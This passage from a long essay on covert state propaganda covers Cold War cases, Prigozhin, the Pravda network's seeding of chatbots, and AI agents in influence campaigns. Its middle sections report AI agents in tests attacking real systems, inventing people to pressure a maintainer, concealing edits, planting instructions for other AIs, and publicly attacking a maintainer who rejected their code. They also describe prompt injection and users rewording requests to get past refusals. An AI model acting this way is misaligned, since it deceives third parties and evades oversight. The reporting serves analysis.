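The uprising had ample causes inside Hungary, so it would be wrong to say that the broadcasts caused it. A West German inquiry concluded that the station had not promised armed help, though some of its remarks could be misunderstood. Some of the most criticised programmes, including the station's early attacks on Imre Nagy, the reformist prime minister, broadly followed its American guidance, so stricter compliance would not have prevented them.

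A small number of scripts went beyond or against their instructions. The more serious failure was that Griffith could describe the problem precisely in December but not while the programmes were on the air. The Americans controlled the transmitters and could easily have stopped the operator, but no one could control the effects of a broadcast once listeners had heard it.

### Yevgeny Prigozhin

Yevgeny Prigozhin grew rich on catering contracts with the Russian state. He then financed the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg whose staff posed as ordinary people on social media, and the Wagner Group, which fought in Ukraine, Syria and several African countries. For years he denied any link to Wagner and sued journalists who reported one. This suited the Kremlin, which could use his organisations without taking responsibility for them.

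An American grand jury indicted Prigozhin, the agency and others in 2018 for interfering in the 2016 presidential election. No public document shows how closely the Kremlin directed that work. This is typical of the arrangement, because a businessman who wants state contracts may work out what would please the president without being given an order.

Prigozhin's position changed after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, when the army needed Wagner's men. In September he admitted that he had founded Wagner. In November he boasted of interfering in American elections, and the following February he said that he had created and run the Internet Research Agency. He made these admissions when publicity became more useful to him than secrecy, and they undid the deniability that the state had maintained for years.

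Prigozhin then used his skills against the defence ministry, part of the state that sponsored him. In videos on Telegram he accused the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, and the chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, of starving Wagner of ammunition. In June 2023 the ministry ordered irregular units to sign contracts with it by 1 July, which would have ended his independence. On 23 June he said publicly that the ministry had misled the country about the reasons for the war. The next day his men took over a military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, and a column drove to within about 200 kilometres of Moscow, shooting down Russian aircraft on the way. He called off the advance after the president of Belarus helped arrange a deal. Two months later he died in a plane crash.

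The Russian state could see what Yevgeny Prigozhin was doing because he published his complaints himself, but it could no longer direct him. On 24 June 2023 it had to bargain with him to end his mutiny. Paying Wagner had not secured his obedience either. Vladimir Putin said afterwards that the state had paid the group more than 86 billion roubles in the year to May 2023.

Prigozhin's mutiny depended on Wagner's soldiers, but his media work had given him an audience inside Russia that was used to hearing from him directly. Parts of his organisation outlasted him. Politology, the group behind the radio operation in Bangui, came out of Wagner's influence branch. According to Anthropic, that branch passed to Russian foreign intelligence in late 2023.

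### AI agents that did more than anyone asked

In July 2026 an AI agent used fake identities to try to change a stranger's decision, although nobody had asked it to deceive anyone. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, was testing whether the agent could find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, the agent instead tried to place malicious code in a real open-source project, researched its maintainers, and invented several people to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm outside the test.

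AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five.

The conditions encouraged this. AISI had turned off the safeguards against hacking, allowed internet access and not told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible by legitimate means, but agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed. The activity began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July, only because general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and shut the runs down within about an hour. As in Munich in 1956, the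 people in charge could easily stop the operator once they knew what it was doing.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), published in October, repeated the scenario in simulation to examine how Mythos 5 had understood its situation. The model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. AISI (2026) considers the findings relevant beyond testing, because people increasingly give models long tasks without supervision.

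In four incidents during security exercises, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but an error had left them connected. In July Anthropic, which then knew of three of the incidents, described them as closer to operational failures because it thought the models believed they were in a simulation. In September it assessed all four and concluded that the models had shown "biased reasoning", reading the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and "recklessness" in pursuing the task despite possible harm.

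The incidents differed in how readily the models stopped, which matters for control. One research model stopped its attack as soon as it realised the target was real, although it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the episode. Claude Opus 4.7 knew it was attacking a real company but assumed it had permission, and it attacked much less often when given hints that it did not. Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated exercise with no legitimate solution, it took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, against roughly 30 per cent for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about how well such simulations predict real behaviour.

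Anthropic found no sign in its four incidents that a model had pursued any goal beyond its assigned task. This is the main difference from Prigozhin, who had ambitions of his own. The models kept to the sponsor's goal but disregarded limits the sponsor had taken for granted. Radio Free Europe's exiles are a closer match, since they shared their employer's stated goal and a few pursued it further than the employer was willing to go.

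The same assessment gives a further reason to trust a separate log of actions over an agent's own account. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems, which reads a model's written reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that nobody was monitoring the agents in any of the year's incidents.

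All these agents had been told to hack something, which is a different job from writing political comments. A more similar case occurred outside testing. Anthropic (2026) describes an autonomous agent that offered a change to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When a human maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision. Agents in an influence campaign would often face rejection too, since editors reject articles and moderators delete posts. An agent could start a public quarrel with a journalist even though its sponsor wanted a quiet campaign. State sponsors may face a greater risk of such behavior than ordinary users, because some of them remove a model's safeguards before they start.

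### Refusal and the model maker's rules

Agents can also do less than the sponsor wants. A hosted model works for its user but within its maker's rules, which economists would call "common agency" because one agent answers to several principals. One such model refused to plan the campaign against Japan's future prime minister.

The Russian operation in the Central African Republic shows more precisely where the maker's rules took effect. The user in Bangui ran an extensive programme of political control alongside the radio work, including regularly updated files on opposition politicians, forged letters from the gendarmerie and the defence ministry, and talking points for the president's spokesperson. The national broadcaster also received material from Russian state media in exchange for places on a Russian training scheme for foreign journalists.

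Claude did most of what the user asked. It refused most clearly when asked to name real people as militants, so the user cited anonymous sources instead. Claude also pointed out that a scoring system for the station's staff gave weight to their politics. The user gave the criteria neutral names and kept the scores.

Relabelling the staff scores in response to the first objection changed nothing of substance, but dropping the names in response to the second may have mattered a great deal, because security forces can arrest a person named on the radio more easily than an unnamed militant. Anthropic does not report what happened to these people, and the user could have put their names back by hand.

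Something similar happened with the Malaysian platform. Claude identified one fabricated dossier as material for political defamation and balked at wording that openly described a psychological operation. The operators negotiated milder wording and kept building the platform.

These cases suggest that refusals constrain single acts better than whole campaigns. A model can recognise a request to endanger a named person from the request itself, but a campaign's purpose is harder to recognise when the user has planned it elsewhere and asks only for a script or a job description. In Bangui, most of the planning appears to have taken place before anyone typed a prompt. Claude refused both complete campaigns in Anthropic's simulations, but the instructions there stated the aim, so these refusals are weak evidence of how often it would refuse the same work in pieces.

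A refusal is a mild loss of control for the sponsor because it is immediate and visible, whereas a human subordinate who dislikes an order may accept it and quietly do nothing. But the sponsor cannot predict exactly when the model maker's rules will apply, and the maker can change them in the next version. A sponsor that switches to an open-weight model escapes the maker's control, but it also loses the last party that might have objected to a disastrous order.

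### Hostile instructions in what the agent reads

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, so it may follow something in a web page or message that looks like an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection. An essay from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) warns that hostile groups could use it to extract sensitive information from agents or make them spread disinformation, and that connections between agents would make the consequences harder to predict.

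Agents doing influence work are unusually exposed to planted instructions because they have to read what strangers write, and some of those strangers will be hostile. An agent that summarises a company's own files, by contrast, can work from material its owner trusts. A hijacked agent might reveal its instructions, drop its political line or start arguing for the other side. None of the state campaigns described so far is known to have lost an agent this way. In AISI's test, an agent attempted such an attack itself, planting instructions where it expected other AI systems to read and obey them.

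The Stasi's penetration of the Berlin group is the nearest historical equivalent to capturing an AI agent with planted instructions. Recruiting an informer took time, involved some risk and gave access to one person's knowledge. A planted instruction takes almost no effort to write and can reach every agent that reads the page. But an informer could stay in place for years, while a sponsor that notices a captured agent can restart it from a clean copy of its instructions. The restarted agent remains vulnerable to the same text until someone fixes the weakness.

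### One flaw in many copies

Human operators made different mistakes at different times. Suppose a provocation has a 1 per cent chance of making any given operator do something disastrous. With 1,000 people who react independently, the sponsor should expect about 10 disasters, usually between 4 and 16. Now suppose the operators are 1,000 copies of one model, and there is a 1 per cent chance that they share a flaw the provocation triggers in all of them. The average is still 10, but the result would be either no disasters, which is far more likely, or 1,000 at once. A sponsor that had run the system safely for months would have learned little about the second outcome.

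Real agents fall between these extremes. Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs at AISI, so copies of one model did not all behave alike on very similar tasks. But the copies were not independent either. AISI found that one agent had left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them. In Anthropic's incident with Opus 4.7, four separate runs attacked the same wrong company for the same reason.

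Automated systems can also trigger reactions in one another. SIPRI cites the "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading programs reacting to one another helped erase about $1 trillion of the value of American shares in about 15 minutes. Most of the value returned the same day because exchanges could pause trading and cancel some trades. A false story that 1,000 agents posted at once would be harder to undo.

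Nothing in the record suggests that an AI agent will act as Prigozhin did. It has no career to advance, no homeland to liberate and no soldiers, and a sponsor that controls the computers can switch it off. The people who own or rent the agents may still have such ambitions. Prigozhin's troll company needed hundreds of employees, which limited what he could do in secret. One employee, Lyudmila Savchuk, gave the company's internal documents to journalists in 2015 and then sued it. If a contractor replaced such a staff with agents, fewer people could expose him, and the state that hired him would have fewer people to question about what he was doing.

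## How propaganda returns to the sponsor's own public and analysts

Even an obedient operator cannot control who believes a story after it is published. The story's path back to the sponsor's country often begins with a small outlet abroad. An intelligence officer gives a false report to a newspaper, which prints it as its own. A news agency's correspondent in the same city files a version that credits "local press reports". Larger papers then cite the agency and leave out the newspaper. An editor in the sponsor's capital sees that several respectable organisations have reported the story, and an intelligence analyst there may count each report as separate confirmation. This is called circular reporting, in which one source looks like many because each outlet repeats another.

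Once a newspaper has printed a planted report, everyone who repeats it can be acting in good faith. That repetition makes the campaign succeed abroad, but it also removes the details that might let someone at home recognise the report. The officer who planted it could identify it, but usually works in a different part of the government from the analyst and may not discuss the operation.

### The Church Committee on "fallout"

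A U.S. Senate committee chaired by Frank Church investigated the American intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976, and in its final report it used the word "fallout" for propaganda that came back to the United States. Until February 1976 the CIA had covert relationships with about 50 American journalists or employees of American media organisations. By the end of 1967 it had also produced, subsidised or sponsored well over 1,000 books, about a quarter of them in English. More often than not, the author did not know about the subsidy.

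The CIA could hardly keep its English-language books from American readers. E. Howard Hunt, who had managed the agency's contacts with American publishers in the late 1960s, testified that Americans had to be able to see, review and buy Praeger's books because it was a commercial publisher. The CIA had also agreed with the British not to propagandise their people, which removed another large English-speaking audience. CIA records from 1967 state that certain books about China circulated mainly in the United States "as a prelude to later distribution abroad". The term "fallout" understates this, because the home audience came first. At least once, a writer under contract to the CIA reviewed an agency book in The New York Times.

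The CIA also owned two news services in Europe, and more than 30 American newspapers subscribed to the larger one. The agency told senior officials at the major American dailies that it controlled both services. This warned some editors but did not protect readers of the smaller papers.

During its 1970 campaign in Chile, the CIA recorded its propaganda reaching the American press. A cable summary for 25 September listed seven Latin American cities where the press was still repeating the agency's material, and said that The New York Times and The Washington Post had also carried items. It described the coverage as good. Officers who measured their work by the number of outlets repeating it had little reason to object when American newspapers did so.

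In 1974 and 1975 the CIA gave $170,000 a year to the publications of a Vietnamese institution it had inspired. The Vietnamese embassy in the United States distributed the institution's magazine to American readers, including the offices of every senator and representative. The agency's records show no intention to influence Americans, but the magazine it helped fund went to the legislators who were deciding how much to support South Vietnam.

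A former official told the Senate committee that British intelligence in the nineteenth century could plant an outrageous story in a local paper and be fairly confident that nobody elsewhere would hear of it, but that this was no longer possible. In 1967, Desmond FitzGerald, who ran the CIA's clandestine operations, banned the agency from publishing in the United States, but he called fallout from foreign publications "inevitable and consequently permissible". Fallout is not permissible just because it is inevitable, since an agency could respond by planting fewer stories.

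The investigation produced good figures on books, journalists and subscribers, but none on how many people changed their minds. In the case of China, which few Americans could visit in the 1960s, the committee concluded only that the CIA may have helped shape American attitudes.

### A ship in Vietnam and a book about terrorism

Ralph McGehee, who spent 25 years in the CIA and became one of its harshest critics, called the American people "the primary target audience of its lies" in a passage reproduced in JFKCountercoup's *Ralph McGehee* (2020). In his view, the propaganda that reached Americans was meant for them rather than fallout from operations aimed at foreigners.

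McGehee's best-known example dates from February 1965, when the State Department published a white paper arguing that North Vietnam was directing and supplying the war in the South. Its evidence included a ship carrying communist-made weapons, which American and South Vietnamese forces had discovered in Vung Ro Bay that month. McGehee wrote that the CIA had staged a discovery of this kind. In his account, officers took communist-made weapons from the agency's warehouses, loaded them onto a Vietnamese coastal vessel, faked a firefight, and brought in reporters and international observers to see the evidence. Philip Liechty, another former officer, told The Washington Post in 1982 that he had read plans for such an operation.

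Vietnamese histories published since the war identify the ship at Vung Ro as a North Vietnamese vessel on a secret sea supply route. The CIA could have planned a fake shipment while real ones were arriving, so Liechty may have told the truth about the plans. But the evidence that the agency staged the discovery at Vung Ro is weak. If it did, the American public was the intended audience, so the case would be deliberate deception at home rather than propaganda returning from abroad. Within weeks, the journalist I. F. Stone tested the white paper's larger argument against the Pentagon's own figures and showed that communist-made weapons were a small share of those captured from the guerrillas.

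CIA disinformation may have reached the agency's own leaders through Claire Sterling's book *The Terror Network* (1981). Sterling, an American journalist based in Italy, hinted strongly that the Soviet Union was orchestrating international terrorism. Alexander Haig, the secretary of state, endorsed the book, and a Senate subcommittee held hearings on its findings. Tim Wilson, a historian of terrorism, argues in CSTPV's *Croissant Theory at 40* (2021) that some of her claims about links between Moscow and Italy's Red Brigades seem to have begun as CIA disinformation. Melvin Goodman, who analysed Soviet policy at the CIA at the time, later said the book contained stories the agency had planted in European newspapers. On this account, Sterling found the stories in Europe, and William Casey, the agency's director, then read them in her book.

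This is plausible, but nobody has published a planted article beside the passage that supposedly came from it, and a reporter in Italy could have heard the same suspicions from many people. Casey's behaviour also suggests that he did not need the planted stories. Lincoln Gordon, a former president of Johns Hopkins University, reviewed the question for the CIA and found insufficient evidence that Moscow was the driving force behind nearly all international terrorism. According to CSTPV, Casey passed this on to Ronald Reagan with the remark that "you and I know better". Since he dismissed his own agency's review, he would probably have believed a book that contained no planted stories. Propaganda return is most dangerous when it confirms what a leader already thinks, but its separate effect is also hardest to prove in those cases.

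### The Soviet AIDS story

On 17 July 1983 *Patriot*, an Indian newspaper that the KGB had helped to set up, printed an anonymous letter, supposedly from a well-known American scientist. The letter claimed that the Pentagon had created AIDS in weapons experiments at Fort Detrick, an army laboratory in Maryland, and was about to move the work to Pakistan. No other outlet picked up the story. In a 2009 history of the campaign in the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence*, Thomas Boghardt points out that much of the letter was accurate information about the disease and earlier American weapons research. It also contained slips typical of a translated text, such as "virus flu".

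The KGB revived the story two years later. In a telegram dated 7 September 1985, it asked Bulgarian intelligence to help persuade foreigners that secret American experiments had caused the epidemic. Christopher Nehring found the telegram in the Bulgarian archives, and he and Douglas Selvage published it in the Wilson Center's *Operation “Denver”*. On 30 October the Soviet newspaper *Literaturnaya Gazeta* told the story to its own readers and cited *Patriot* as a source. The KGB often published stories abroad first so that Soviet media could quote a foreign newspaper. It had therefore planned for the story to reach Soviet citizens.

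Jakob Segal, a retired biophysicist in East Berlin, gave the claim a scientific form in a pamphlet he wrote with his wife Lilli and a colleague. They argued that scientists at Fort Detrick had made the AIDS virus by combining two existing viruses and had tested it on prisoners, who carried it to New York after their release. In 1986 Soviet and East German officers handed out the pamphlet at a summit of non-aligned countries in Zimbabwe, and the press in 25 African countries repeated its claims. By late 1987 the story had appeared in more than 200 periodicals in 80 countries.

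Boghardt thinks somebody connected with the Stasi probably gave Segal the supposed evidence. Selvage and Nehring leave the question open, because 90 per cent of the files of the Stasi's foreign intelligence branch have disappeared. Segal seems to have fully believed the evidence.

Segal believed the story and took it to the East German government. In 1986 he sent the party leadership a memorandum predicting that AIDS would cripple the American economy and armed forces, and warning that Washington might attack first while it still could. He then met Karl Seidel, the head of the central committee's health department, who took the theory seriously enough to recommend the Segals as consultants to the national AIDS task force. Kurt Hager, the party's chief ideologue, agreed but kept the theory out of official publications. Hager probably knew about the disinformation campaign in general terms,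 but there is no sign that Seidel did.

East Germany opened its medical task force to Segal, the main advocate of a falsehood that its intelligence service was spreading abroad. The harm at home seems to have been small, because the experts resisted the claim. Niels Sönnichsen, who led the task force, told a West German magazine that it was an unproven and not very original hypothesis. A government with fewer independent specialists might have suffered more harm.

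American officials meanwhile tracked and rebutted the story through the Active Measures Working Group, an interagency committee. Researchers had searched *Patriot* only as far back as January 1984, so in November 1986 a State Department spokesman wrongly said that it had never printed such an article. *Literaturnaya Gazeta* replied by reproducing the page. The group had more success when it publicised the views of Soviet bloc scientists who rejected the theory, including the leading Soviet AIDS expert, Viktor Zhdanov.

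By 1987 AIDS was spreading in the Soviet Union, and Soviet researchers wanted to work with American ones, but the campaign put this cooperation at risk. On 23 October Secretary of State George Shultz complained to Mikhail Gorbachev that the Soviet Union had been peddling "bum dope" about AIDS. Shortly afterwards the Soviet Academy of Sciences disowned the theory in the government newspaper *Izvestia*. American pressure worked largely because the Soviet government now needed research cooperation that the United States could withhold.

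Another Soviet newspaper still repeated the story on the day of the disavowal, and Radio Moscow broadcast an uncritical interview with Segal the following February. Yevgeny Primakov, the head of Russian foreign intelligence, finally confirmed the KGB's role in 1992.

In a 2005 study, long after the KGB's campaign had ended, nearly half of African Americans thought that AIDS was man-made, and 12 per cent thought that the CIA had created and spread it. The KGB was not solely responsible. Similar rumours had arisen independently among gay Americans, and black Americans had good reason to distrust health officials after the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left several hundred black men with syphilis untreated. Selvage and Nehring treat mentions of Fort Detrick as a sign of the KGB's influence, because its campaign popularised that detail.

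Research summarised by Nicoli Nattrass of the University of Cape Town links AIDS conspiracy beliefs in the United States and South Africa to risky sex, less HIV testing and poorer adherence to treatment. Distrust of doctors could cause both the beliefs and the behaviour, so the link does not show how many infections the story caused. If the story caused even a small share of infections, the campaign did lasting harm that disavowing it could not undo. The Pentagon's covert campaign against a Chinese vaccine created the same danger decades later.

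### How planted text gets into a chatbot's answers

A planted story can now return to the sponsor's country through a chatbot, without a news agency repeating it. False text can get into a chatbot's answers in two ways, the first of which is training. Developers gather text from many web pages, filter it, and train a model to predict it. The model learns claims that recur in the text, usually without a reliable record of their sources. An article published in 2024 can therefore affect an answer in 2026, even if the publisher has since deleted it.

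False articles can also reach chatbot answers through search. When a user asks about recent events, many chatbots look for relevant web pages and base their answer on them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A false article can appear in an answer soon after a search engine indexes it, but it stops appearing this way if the search engine removes it.

In both cases the user reads a summary. The *Patriot* letter passed through several newspapers before its origin was lost, but a chatbot can leave out the source in a single answer. The chatbot also answers anyone who asks, so a falsehood written for readers in Denmark or Niger can reach the sponsor's own diplomats if they ask it the same question.

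### The Pravda network

The most closely studied case is a group of about 150 websites called the Pravda network, unrelated to the Soviet newspaper of that name. The network copies material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin commentators and republishes it in dozens of languages, according to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, traced its administration to TigerWeb, a company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of its English-language sites averaged only 955 visitors a month.

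The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit group, suspected that the network was writing for AI models because it published so many articles for so few readers. The group called this "LLM grooming", using the abbreviation for large language model. The inference is reasonable but not certain, because a contractor paid per article would publish just as many.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested 10 chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It prompted each chatbot about each claim three times, once with a neutral question, once assuming that the claim was true, and once posing as a user trying to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 34 per cent repeated the falsehood, 48 per cent debunked it, and the rest did neither. Fifty-six answers, or 12 per cent, linked to false stories on the network's sites.

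A smaller academic study, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), reached a much more reassuring conclusion. It put 13 prompts to four chatbots, using four separate copies of each in Britain and four in Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 5 per cent supported a false claim. Eight per cent cited a Pravda site, usually while warning that the claim was unverified or linking it to disinformation, and 1 per cent cited one in support of a falsehood.

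The two studies differ much more on how often chatbots repeated the network's falsehoods than on how often they cited the network (12 and 8 per cent). The prompts probably explain much of the larger gap. Two thirds of NewsGuard's prompts either assumed the falsehood was true or were designed to elicit it. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a brief caution, whereas the academic study measured whether the chatbot confirmed the claim. A weakness of the academic study is that its 416 answers came from 13 prompts, each used 32 times, so they show how consistent the chatbots were but not how they would have handled other questions.

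The academic study attributes the citations to "data voids", subjects that reliable sources barely cover and where the chatbots had nothing better to retrieve. All 34 answers that cited the network came from narrow prompts, some of which the researchers had modelled on claims found only in Pravda stories. The study treats this as evidence against grooming, but the two explanations overlap. A network that publishes on thousands of obscure subjects will be the only source on some of them, and filling such gaps may be how grooming works. The results do count against the stronger fear that the volume of the network's output has changed what chatbots say about well-covered events.

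### Measurements from 2026

Later tests show that the problem persists, though how large it appears depends largely on the questions asked. In July 2026 the British think tank Demos analysed about 3,000 answers from five models on claims made by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a propaganda outfit that Yevgeny Prigozhin created. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian summary, reports that about one answer in six supported or amplified the claims and 52 per cent debunked them. Another 31 per cent used the foundation's narratives without naming their source. These unattributed answers matter most for propaganda return, because readers who would distrust the foundation don't see its name.

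In October 2026, GDI, a group that rates disinformation risk, published *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*. The report tested language models on subjects chosen because they had little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70 per cent of their answers on these subjects.

| Study | What it asked about | Answers | Repeated or supported the claims |
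|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false claims, each in three styles | 450 from 10 chatbots | 34% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | 13 prompts, from widely debunked claims to obscure ones | 416 from 4 chatbots | 5% |
| Demos, July 2026 | Claims by Prigozhin's foundation | About 3,000 from 5 models | About 17% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Subjects with little mainstream coverage | 128 from each of 2 models | 70–71% |

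The studies used different models, claims and scoring, so the rise from 5 to 70 per cent is not a trend. It does fit the idea of data voids quite well, and it suggests that better models have not removed the weakness. Models usually correct a famous falsehood, but they may repeat a planted one when the user asks about a minor official in a small country. Intelligence analysts ask about such obscure subjects more often than most people do.

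Chatbots also pass on propaganda with its source named, so a user who sees the name RT can at least discount the claim. ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, found that almost a fifth of the chatbot answers it tested cited sources attributed to the Russian state. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (September 2026) reported a finding by Reporters Without Borders that most chatbots give users access to Russian outlets under EU sanctions.

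These studies were designed to measure a danger to the countries that Russia targets, and they contain little evidence about what Russians see. The material appears to be reaching Russian-language sources. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counted 1,907 links to the network on Wikipedia, 922 of them on Russian-language pages. Russians read Wikipedia, and developers commonly train models on it. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model for European languages whose developers considered propaganda in Russian-language text serious enough to need special filtering. They excluded sites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, and knew of no earlier model whose developers had taken such steps.

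A developer in Russia could hardly filter out state media as contaminated training data, so models built there may absorb more of the state's own falsehoods than foreign models do. No measurement has confirmed this. The added harm to ordinary Russians may be modest, because they already hear the same claims on television. A chatbot would mainly make those claims appear to come from an independent source, as *Patriot* did for Soviet readers.

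### A state that analyses its own agents' posts

Propaganda could also return more directly. Governments use software to summarise foreign news and social media, and a state that also runs AI agents on those platforms could mistake their posts for public opinion. There is no publicly documented case of this. The closest example is the Malaysian platform that counted its own fake accounts' likes, but those figures went to people who had ordered the campaign, not to intelligence analysts.

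Suppose a foreign ministry samples 10,000 posts about another country's leader. Real users wrote 8,000 of them, and 30 per cent of these are hostile. The ministry's own agents wrote the other 2,000, all hostile. Its software would report that 44 per cent of the posts were hostile, and the ministry might conclude that the leader was vulnerable and the campaign was working. It could then deploy more agents, which would raise the figure again.

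The ministry could prevent this by excluding its agents' accounts, if whoever ran them shared a list. Its agents may also produce too few posts to matter, and a good analyst would consult polls, diplomats and intercepted communications as well. The risk is greatest for a small country or an obscure subject, where real posts are scarce and a few hundred agents could account for most of the discussion.

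### Recalling a falsehood, and labelling it

The *Patriot* letter that the KGB planted had one original text with a date, but American officials who were looking for it failed to find it at first. Spending one minute on each article that the Pravda network published in 2024 would take 60,000 hours, or about 30 working years. AI agents make tracing even harder if they word every post differently, because investigators can't search for a single sentence. Once other people have translated, paraphrased or summarised the posts, the sponsor may not recognise them.

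Deleting the originals helps with chatbots that search the web, though copies on other sites remain. It does not affect a model that has already learned the claim. The model's developer can retrain it or add a correction, but a sponsor that asks for this has to reveal which falsehoods it planted. If the model is open-weight, old copies stay in use on private machines even if the developer corrects it.

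A government can protect at least some of its own officials from its propaganda by telling them which stories are false. According to the Senate committee, the CIA's operations staff in the 1970s had to notify the agency's analysts if black propaganda might influence senior officials or affect intelligence estimates, and the CIA coordinated regularly with the State Department's intelligence bureau. The notification rule did not cover grey propaganda, and it did not protect the public or Congress. Legal limits on domestic propaganda did not protect them either, because stories planted abroad could still reach the United States.

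AI agents could make such a system more thorough. A sponsor could use their logs to compile a register of everything it had published, and its analysts' software could check incoming material against it. This would catch exact copies and posts from known accounts, and it would largely solve the problem of the ministry that counted its own agents. It would be much less reliable at catching paraphrases in newspapers or chatbot answers. If the register caught 95 per cent of 1,000 returning items, 50 would still get through, and analysts might trust those more because they had passed the check.

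Secrecy limits how many people can use the register. A list of every false account and story would be valuable to a hostile service, so the operations staff would want to restrict it. But the analysts who most need it may be in other departments. The staff could let an analyst submit a text and receive only a warning, without details of the operation, though even that warning reveals that the government is behind the story.

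Allies would depend on the sponsor's honesty about which stories it had planted. In a September 1985 telegram, the KGB told the Bulgarians that "facts" in the Indian press were evidence of the Pentagon's involvement in AIDS, without saying that the KGB had planted them.

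## Whether an AI agent hides the sponsor or exposes it

A register of planted stories would keep a government's own analysts from being misled by them, but anyone who obtained it would have proof that the government planted the stories. Most of the records a sponsor needs to run a covert campaign could expose it in the same way. Using an AI agent changes which records exist and who holds them.

The US National Security Council set the standard test of deniability on 18 June 1948 in NSC 10/2, the directive that put the CIA in charge of covert operations, including propaganda. The US State Department's *U.S. Covert Actions and Counter-Insurgency Programs* quotes the directive's two conditions. People without authorisation should not be able to see that the American government was responsible, and "if uncovered the US Government can plausibly disclaim any responsibility for them". The second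 condition, plausible deniability, lets a sponsor credibly disclaim an operation after its discovery. The council had first made the CIA responsible for psychological warfare in December 1947, partly because the agency had funds it could spend without detailed accounts, which lowered the risk of exposure in Washington.

### The Congress for Cultural Freedom

The Congress for Cultural Freedom, an association of anti-communist writers and scholars that began in Berlin in 1950, was one of the CIA's most successful fronts. By 1960 it had committees in 19 countries and published or sponsored 16 journals, including the British monthly *Encounter*. Michael Josselson, a CIA agent, ran it from Paris. Warner, then deputy chief of the CIA's history staff, told its story in *Hearts and Minds*, a secret study that the National Archives dates to 1999. The agency has released it with many passages blacked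 out.

The cover was plausible because much of the money appeared to come from the Farfield Foundation, whose best-known trustee, Julius Fleischmann, really was rich. According to the CIA study, the *Encounter* editor Irving Kristol met the trustees at a party and thought they could easily afford the magazine's deficit of about $40,000 a year. Rumours of secret American funding had nonetheless circulated since 1950, so the Congress's deniability depended partly on people who preferred not to ask. Walter Laqueur, who co-edited another of the Congress's journals, later admitted that he had not tried very hard to find out.

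The secrecy around the CIA's funding of the Congress for Cultural Freedom broke down over three years, mainly because of tax records. In 1964 a congressional inquiry into foundations drew attention to eight that appeared to pass on CIA money. Researchers then worked through their tax filings, and in May 1966 *The Nation* reported that $100,000 had gone this way to another CIA-backed group, American Friends of the Middle East. In April, *The New York Times* had linked the Congress for Cultural Freedom and the magazine *Encounter* to the agency, in a passage quoted in O'Brien's *Some Encounters with the Culturally Free*. Several eminent people publicly vouched for the organization's independence, including John Kenneth Galbraith, who already knew about the CIA's money for its Indian magazine, *Quest*. The agency cut its ties to the organization that September.

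In February 1967 the magazine *Ramparts* revealed that the CIA had funded the National Student Association. A former employee of the association had given the magazine the story, and its reporters confirmed it by tracing the association's donors to foundations that had no visible income. The government then admitted the funding. According to the CIA study, other journalists could now check their own leads against a confirmed link, and in less than a week they exposed dozens of organisations.

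The exposure spread quickly because the groups shared conduits. Sharing them saves money and labour, but one discovery can expose the whole network. Once reporters knew that a foundation was a conduit, they suspected every group it had paid. LKM, the French advertising agency, made a similar mistake in 2025. It ran its fake news sites from shared infrastructure, and on 11 September several of them published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes. Anthropic could then connect the apparently independent sites to one account.

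The CIA had also weakened its own control of the Congress to keep it credible. Josselson insisted that the Congress must be free to criticise the United States, and in 1953 the Congress asked President Eisenhower to spare Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, who were awaiting execution for passing atomic secrets to Moscow. The American branch was harder to manage. When its members quarrelled over Senator Joseph McCarthy in 1952, Frank Wisner, who ran the CIA's covert operations, had to telephone the historian Arthur Schlesinger and ask him to calm things down, because an order would have revealed the CIA's sponsorship to members who did not know about it. In 1954 the branch helped publish a book attacking McCarthy, against the agency's wishes, and the agency stopped funding the branch.

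In the study, the CIA's own historian calls the *Ramparts* affair one of the worst operational breakdowns in the agency's history but judges the Congress a net success. The historian argues that the Congress helped dissidents in Eastern Europe and that exposure did little lasting harm to the prominent intellectuals involved. An agency's historian is not a neutral judge, and the passage just before this verdict is blacked out. But the Congress operated for 16 years under persistent suspicion, which suggests that deniability can be useful without being complete.

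### Open secrets

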